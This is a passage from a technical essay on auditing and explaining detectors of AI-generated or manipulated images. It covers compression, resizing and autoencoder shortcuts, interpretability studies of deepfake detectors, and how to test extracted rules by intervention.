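They then built a model that does process each part separately, and combines parts only in pairs that the explanation lists. On the bird photographs, the rank correlation between a part's stated contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models. Accuracy was 91.9%, against 92.6% for a version without the restriction. This supports Rudin's preference for models with reliable built-in explanations, provided that somebody checks those explanations by intervention. But it doesn't help an auditor who has to judge a detector another company has already built.

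Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends explanations of black boxes by comparing them to idealizations in science. Physicists learn a lot from models that ignore friction, although every real surface has some. Sullivan also points out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to distinguish legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations.

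A surrogate can be wrong in places and still be useful. For example, a rule that ignores the width of a blur may be a useful simplification if the forgery detector responds to most blurred edges. But if the detector responds to resizing, a rule about blur names the wrong cause, and a forger who relied on it would sharpen the edges and still get caught.

The blurred-edge rule is still useful for predicting the detector's answers, as long as readers know that this is all it does. The general warning given to the law students evidently wasn't enough. Printing the test result beside the rule might work better: "the detector flagged 114 of 120 matching photographs; removing the blur changed 8 of those 114 answers". Nobody seems to have tested whether readers would take more notice of that.

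## Applying the method to detectors of manipulated images

An animal classifier can ignore compression, because a compressed photograph of a cow still shows a cow. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) explains why ignoring compression is harder for a detector of AI-generated images. Generated and real images may look identical and differ only in faint traces, and compression or resizing leaves the same kind of traces.

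Deepfake detectors often have to rely on subtle statistical evidence, because forgers can see the obvious flaws and hide them. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes a last stage of production in which edges are blended, colours matched, noise removed and the file saved again. Rules extracted from a detector may therefore not describe the visible flaws that people expect, such as those in the eyes, face edges and lighting.

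A vocabulary for such a detector therefore needs forensic predicates, which are statements about how an image came about that a program has to measure:

| Trace | How it arises | Example predicate | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | JPEG, the usual format for photographs, rounds off fine detail in small blocks | "JPEG quality is below 90" | save the original at several qualities |
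| Resampling | resizing or rotating computes new pixels from their neighbours | "the image was resized" | prepare the image again without resizing |
| Camera noise | every sensor adds its own grain | "noise differs between regions" | change the noise in one region |
| Generator pattern | some generators enlarge a small picture in steps, which can leave a faint grid | "fine detail repeats at regular intervals" | filter out the repeating pattern |
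| Autoencoder smoothing | many generators rebuild the picture from a compressed version, which weakens its finest detail | "fine detail is weak everywhere" | pass an authentic photograph through the same autoencoder |

A file's extension does not reliably indicate whether its image has been JPEG-compressed. Ricker and colleagues excluded one set of generated images because the images had been JPEG-compressed before being saved as PNG, a lossless format. A predicate based on file type would have been wrong for every image in that set.

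Readers can't check most forensic predicates by eye. They need the measuring program to apply the rule list, and a sentence explaining each unfamiliar term.

### Shortcuts through format, size and colour

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examines GenImage, a large collection of natural photographs and images from eight generators. The photographs were JPEGs, mostly saved at a quality of 96 out of 100, while the generated images were uncompressed. A detector could therefore do well on GenImage by recognizing compression.

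When the researchers compressed the generated test images, detectors trained on GenImage classified many more of them as natural. Compression could have destroyed the generators' traces, so the researchers also compressed natural photographs from another collection, which had no such traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of these photographs correctly when they were uncompressed, 94.8% at JPEG quality 95, and all of them at quality 60. This is strong evidence that the detector treated compression as a sign of a natural photograph.

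The detectors also used image size as a shortcut. They made more mistakes on natural photographs that were about the same size as the generated images in their training data. One detector trained on 128-by-128-pixel images did well on most photographs but poorly on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on photographs and generated images with matching compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across the generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one kind of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Removing the two shortcuts may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also balanced the subjects of the training pictures and prepared the test images differently.

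Colour can also affect a detector's output. *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022) took detectors trained on images from one GAN, an older type of generator, and tested them on images from other GANs. Converting the generated images to greyscale lowered the median probability of "fake" by more than 89% for every GAN not used in training.

Newer detectors vary in how they respond to greyscale conversion. In Ricker and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average score for generated images from 0.76 to 0.42 with a detector called RINE and from 0.87 to almost zero with one called SPAI, but most of the six detectors showed no strong shift towards either class. An auditor therefore can't assume that a detector uses colour just because an earlier one did.

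### Telling a shortcut from lost evidence

*BIAS-ID* offers a general test for such shortcuts. Let $C(x)$ be the detector's score for an image, from 0 for real to 1 for AI-generated, and let $T(x)$ be the image after a change such as compression. The score shift is

$$\Delta(x) = C(T(x)) - C(x)$$

The method averages the shift in the detector's score after a change to the image, separately for real and generated images. If both average shifts are in the same direction, the detector treats the change as evidence for one class. If real images score higher after the change and generated ones score lower by a similar amount, the change has probably just removed useful evidence.

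To demonstrate this, Ricker and colleagues trained three small detectors on the same 800 real and 800 generated images, varying only the compression:

| Compression during training | Average shift, real | Average shift, generated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| both classes, at random qualities | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| real images only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| generated images only | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

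The last column shows the absolute value of the sum of the two shifts at each compression level, averaged over the levels. As expected, the detector trained on compressed real images gives lower scores to any compressed image.

Among the six published detectors, AIDE had the largest combined figure for JPEG compression, at 1.074. Its scores fell by an average of 0.547 for real images and 0.528 for generated ones. Compression improved its measured accuracy on the same images, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop in scores.

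The combined figure can also be high when a detector has learned nothing about compression. Suppose a detector scores real images 0.05 and generated ones 0.95 because it responds only to a generator's traces. If compression destroys those traces, the generated images' scores fall to 0.05 while the real images' scores don't change, and the combined figure is 0.90. Real images that the detector wrongly flags provide better evidence, because they have no generator traces to lose and their scores are high enough to fall. AIDE's large shift on real images is therefore more convincing than its combined figure.

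A test like this can detect a large bias with few images, though detecting a small one takes more. With 50 images per set, the estimated shift for AIDE on real images was −0.617, with a 95% interval from −0.717 to −0.514.

### Matched training data and a remaining shortcut

Developers can try to remove shortcuts before training. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) generates versions of real photographs, so that real and generated images show similar content, and adds versions with locally replaced regions. The resulting detector, B-Free, had the lowest combined figure for JPEG compression in Ricker and colleagues' main test, at 0.075. It was less stable on their second pair of collections, and rotating images still affected it.

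*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) reports another shortcut that detectors use on images with inpainted regions. Many inpainting programs pass the whole image through an autoencoder, which slightly changes even the areas that nobody edited. To separate this trace from the edit, the researchers built 30,000 matched sets, each with an original photograph, an ordinary inpainted version, and a version that differed from the original only inside the edited region.

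One detector's accuracy fell from 94.2% on ordinary inpainted images to 55.4% on versions without the wider trace. B-Free's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 81.1%, and to 56% when the edited region covered at most a fifth of the picture. Both versions contained the same generated content, so the small size of the edits can't explain the drop.

In further tests, the first detector flagged 91% of authentic photographs that had passed through the autoencoder without any edit. Replacing all the generated content with real content changed the share of flagged images by only about one percentage point. The autoencoder's trace was usually enough to trigger a flag, and the edit itself made little difference.

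A rule list could easily misidentify the trace that the detector responded to. On a collection of ordinary inpainted images, the rules "if AI filled in a region, manipulated" and "if the whole picture passed through an autoencoder, manipulated" would both match the detector's answers very well, but only the second describes that trace.

### Inside two deepfake detectors

Query tests can't find a trace that nobody thinks to test, which is one reason to examine a detector's internal activity. *The Deepfake Detective* does this for Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, adapted to classify faces as real or fake. The researchers used 250 faces of each kind and trained a sparse autoencoder on each of five layers. It converts a layer's values $x$ into a smaller set of units $h$, then rebuilds the original values as $\hat{x}$. Training minimizes

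$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes activity in the new units, so the autoencoder tends to use only a few of them for each image.

The researchers then added four kinds of flaw to ten faces, each at eight strengths. The flaws were warped geometry, inconsistent lighting, a blurred face edge and mismatched colour. In the fourth of the five layers, the average absolute correlation between a hidden unit's activity and the strength of the flaw reached about 0.5 for warping and blur. Some units responded to a flaw even when it was added to an authentic face. This is good evidence that the network's activity carries information about warping and blur.

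The evidence is weaker for individual units of the sparse autoencoder. Their average correlation with the flaws was 0.117, but unrelated units would average about 0.09 by chance if this figure comes from the same 80 images per flaw. A few hundred of the 16,384 units had correlations above 0.5 and are much more interesting than the average. The paper puts the share of units active on a typical image at 5% to 15% in the main text but 20.8% in the appendix.

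It is less clear whether the detector's answers depend on these units. Accuracy rose when the researchers increased the activity of selected units and fell when they decreased it. They call this causal evidence but report no comparison with randomly chosen units. They also report that the model had near-perfect accuracy on its training faces, which would leave little room for improvement if they used the same faces for this test.

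The choice of flaws limits the study even more. All four are visible, and none involves compression, noise or resizing. The study could therefore show that the detector responds to flaws people expect, but not whether an invisible trace affects it more.

Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, did not choose the concepts in advance. They studied Xception, a convolutional network trained on real videos and four kinds of face manipulation, and had a program find 16 directions in its internal activity. A concept $i$ counts as present at a point in the image if

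$$w_i^{T}x - b_i > 0$$

where $x$ is the network's activity at that point, $w_i$ is the direction used to detect the concept, and $b_i$ is a threshold. The researchers named each concept after looking at the parts of the face it overlapped, its effect on the network's answers, and the five images that activated it most. The table gives the share of test images with four of the concepts:

| Concept | Real | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures | DeepFakes | Face2Face |
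|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fake-nose | 1.1% | 60.5% | 3.1% | 91.4% | 10.9% |
| fake-mouth | 13.0% | 31.5% | 14.9% | 81.7% | 78.7% |
| real-eyes | 84.3% | 12.5% | 80.2% | 6.5% | 21.0% |
| fake-neck | 96.8% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 97.9% |

Concepts like these could serve as predicates in a rule list. By the paper's figures, the rule "if fake-nose, manipulated" would match 33.5% of the test images, and 99% of those are fakes according to their true labels. But it would match 91% of the DeepFakes images and only 3% of the NeuralTextures ones. NeuralTextures images resemble real ones on most of the 16 concepts. If the detector still flags them as manipulated, yes-or-no versions of these concepts can't explain why.

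The names can also be misleading. "Fake-neck" is present in almost every real image, although its name suggests manipulation. "Fake-nose" gives only the location of what the network found, which could be a warped nostril, a compression trace or a change in texture.

To test whether the concepts affect the detector's answers, Vanian and colleagues split the detector's internal activity for an image into a neutral base and the contributions of the 16 concepts. They then combined the base from one image with the contributions from another. In 87.34% of cases, the detector gave the same answer as it did for the second image. This is weaker evidence if they chose the pairs at random, because about 78% of the test images are fakes. Two random images would have the same true label about 66% of the time, so the answers could often match even if the concepts had no effect.

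The researchers also changed selected concepts in images that the detector had misclassified, and corrected 99.8% of the errors. The paper has no comparison with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of this success depends on the particular concepts. The comparison matters because artificially adding a concept can change a detector's answer even if that concept plays no part in its normal answers. For example, adding one of the 16 concepts pushed the network strongly towards "real", although that concept was present in 0.0% of the images.

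### Rules that nobody extracted

Nobody appears to have published a rule list extracted from a trained detector of manipulated images. Some published work contains other rules or explanations that are easy to mistake for extracted ones.

Some detectors use rules from the start. A program measures distances, angles and areas between points on a face, and a rule learner finds combinations that separate real faces from fakes. One condition might be that the angle between the eyebrows and the nose exceeds a set number of degrees. The learner works from true labels, so its rules describe differences between real and fake faces in the training data, not how a separate black-box detector reaches its answers.

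Other systems receive rules as instructions. In *Training-Free In-Context Forensic Chain for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and human experts write 68 rules in 17 categories, including splicing and compression. CLIP selects the rules whose wording best fits each image, and a vision-language model uses them to look for altered regions.

Adding the rules to the model's input slightly improved its ability to find altered pixels. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered pixel gets a higher score than an unaltered one, rose from 0.570 to 0.606. But the presence of the rules in the input doesn't show which of them affected a particular answer. Removing the selected rules one at a time and running the model again would be a better test.

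In *EviStress*, Jing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to classify a face and explain its own answer. In one example, it correctly labels a picture as fake and lists unnatural reflections in the eyes, misaligned features, smooth skin and strange lighting. These are the reasons people expect, and human raters preferred the model's explanations to those of three other models.

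The automatic ratings are less convincing. Three language models scored the explanations for correctly classified images, and *EviStress* had the highest average. But only LLaVA, which *EviStress* is built on, gave it the highest score. The other two gave higher scores to the explanations from Qwen2.5-VL.

These ratings don't measure whether the written reasons caused the answer, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that a good explanation may not be causally faithful. On one data set, added noise lowered the AUC of their visual detector from 91.4% to 70.6%, and JPEG compression lowered it to 82.0%. The detector seems to depend heavily on fine detail, although neither noise nor compression appears in the sample explanation. An auditor could correct the eye reflections in the picture and see whether the answer changes.

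### Running the audit

Ideally, the auditor starts with authentic photographs that have never been compressed and makes the manipulated images from them. The auditor then saves every image, authentic or manipulated, in the same set of versions. For example, 250 authentic photographs and 250 manipulated ones, each saved in four versions (with or without compression, and with or without resizing), give 2,000 files.

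Matching format and size means giving both classes the same mix of formats and sizes, not converting every file to one format. If every file had JPEG quality 90, "JPEG quality is below 95" would be true of all of them, so no rule could use it to explain why the detector's outputs differ. The mix also removes accidental correlations, because blurred edges now occur equally often with and without resizing.

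When only compressed photographs are available, it is better to find out the quality at which they were saved and save the generated images at that quality, leaving the photographs as they are. If both sets are compressed, they do not fully match, because the photographs have then been compressed twice, and Grommelt and colleagues note that a second compression changes an image again.

The auditor then records visible and forensic predicates for every file. The auditor already knows which versions were resized or compressed, but must still measure noise and generator patterns. The predicates should describe the file as submitted, because many detectors crop or shrink images before processing them.

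Extraction then works as for any other classifier, with all versions of a photograph kept on the same side of the split between extraction and test images. The fidelity limit is worth calculating twice, once with only the visible predicates and once with the forensic ones added. If adding them raised the limit substantially on fresh images, that would mean the visible predicates miss something the forensic ones can express.

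Fidelity should then be reported for each type of manipulation, and for at least one generator that is absent from the extraction data. Here is one possible breakdown for the three-rule version of the invented list:

| Images | Number | Same answer as the detector | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 600 | 580 | 97% |
| Pasted patches | 200 | 192 | 96% |
| Face swaps | 100 | 97 | 97% |
| Inpainted regions | 60 | 47 | 78% |
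| Edits by an unseen generator | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Total | 1,000 | 938 | 94% |

The list is close to useless for predicting how the detector classifies edits by the unseen generator, even though the overall figure looks good. With only 40 such images, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 70%, so the auditor should collect more. Breaking the results down by file version is also useful, since a list may predict the detector well on uncompressed images and poorly on compressed ones.

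The last step is to change the traces named in the rules and query the detector again, with a control for each change, as in the earlier resizing test. The control should use a lossless format, because saving in a lossy one will add compression traces.

### Evidence for and against a trace

Suppose an extracted rule says "if JPEG quality is below 90, authentic". The auditor wants to know whether the detector really uses compression as a sign of authenticity, or whether the compressed images in the collection merely had something else in common. These results would help decide:

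| Test | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compress authentic photographs that the detector flags | many flags disappear | the flags remain |
| Replace compressed authentic photographs with their uncompressed originals | new flags appear | the answers stay the same |
| Compress manipulated images that the detector flags | flags disappear, though lost traces could also explain this | the flags remain |
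| Save images again without compression | the answers stay the same | as many answers change as with compression |

The tests on authentic photographs matter most, because these photographs have no traces of manipulation for compression to destroy. The claim becomes much stronger if compression removes flags and returning to the uncompressed originals brings them back. For a trace that supposedly signals manipulation, such as one left by resizing, the equivalent test is to add it to authentic photographs and see whether the detector flags them.

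An unchanged result is evidence only if the test could have shown a change. An authentic photograph that already scores 0.01 can't move much further towards "real". In Nebioglu and colleagues' study, a detector called UnivFD was 55.2% accurate with the autoencoder's trace and 55.0% accurate without it. But it barely detected inpainting in the first place, so this doesn't show that it would be unaffected by the trace in images it did flag.

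The number of images also matters. If the detector flagged 59 suitable photographs and compression changed none of those answers, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that it would change fewer than about 5% of answers for similar photographs. That would refute the claim that the detector usually depends on compression for such images, but it wouldn't rule out a rare effect or an effect in images from another source.

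Some possible shortcuts can't be tested with a simple transformation. If most of the fakes in a detector's training data showed celebrities, the detector may treat a famous face as evidence of manipulation. Ricker and colleagues state that their method doesn't apply to such differences in content, because nobody can remove the celebrity and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. The auditor would instead have to compare authentic photographs of famous and unknown people, taken with the same camera in similar settings and saved in the same way.
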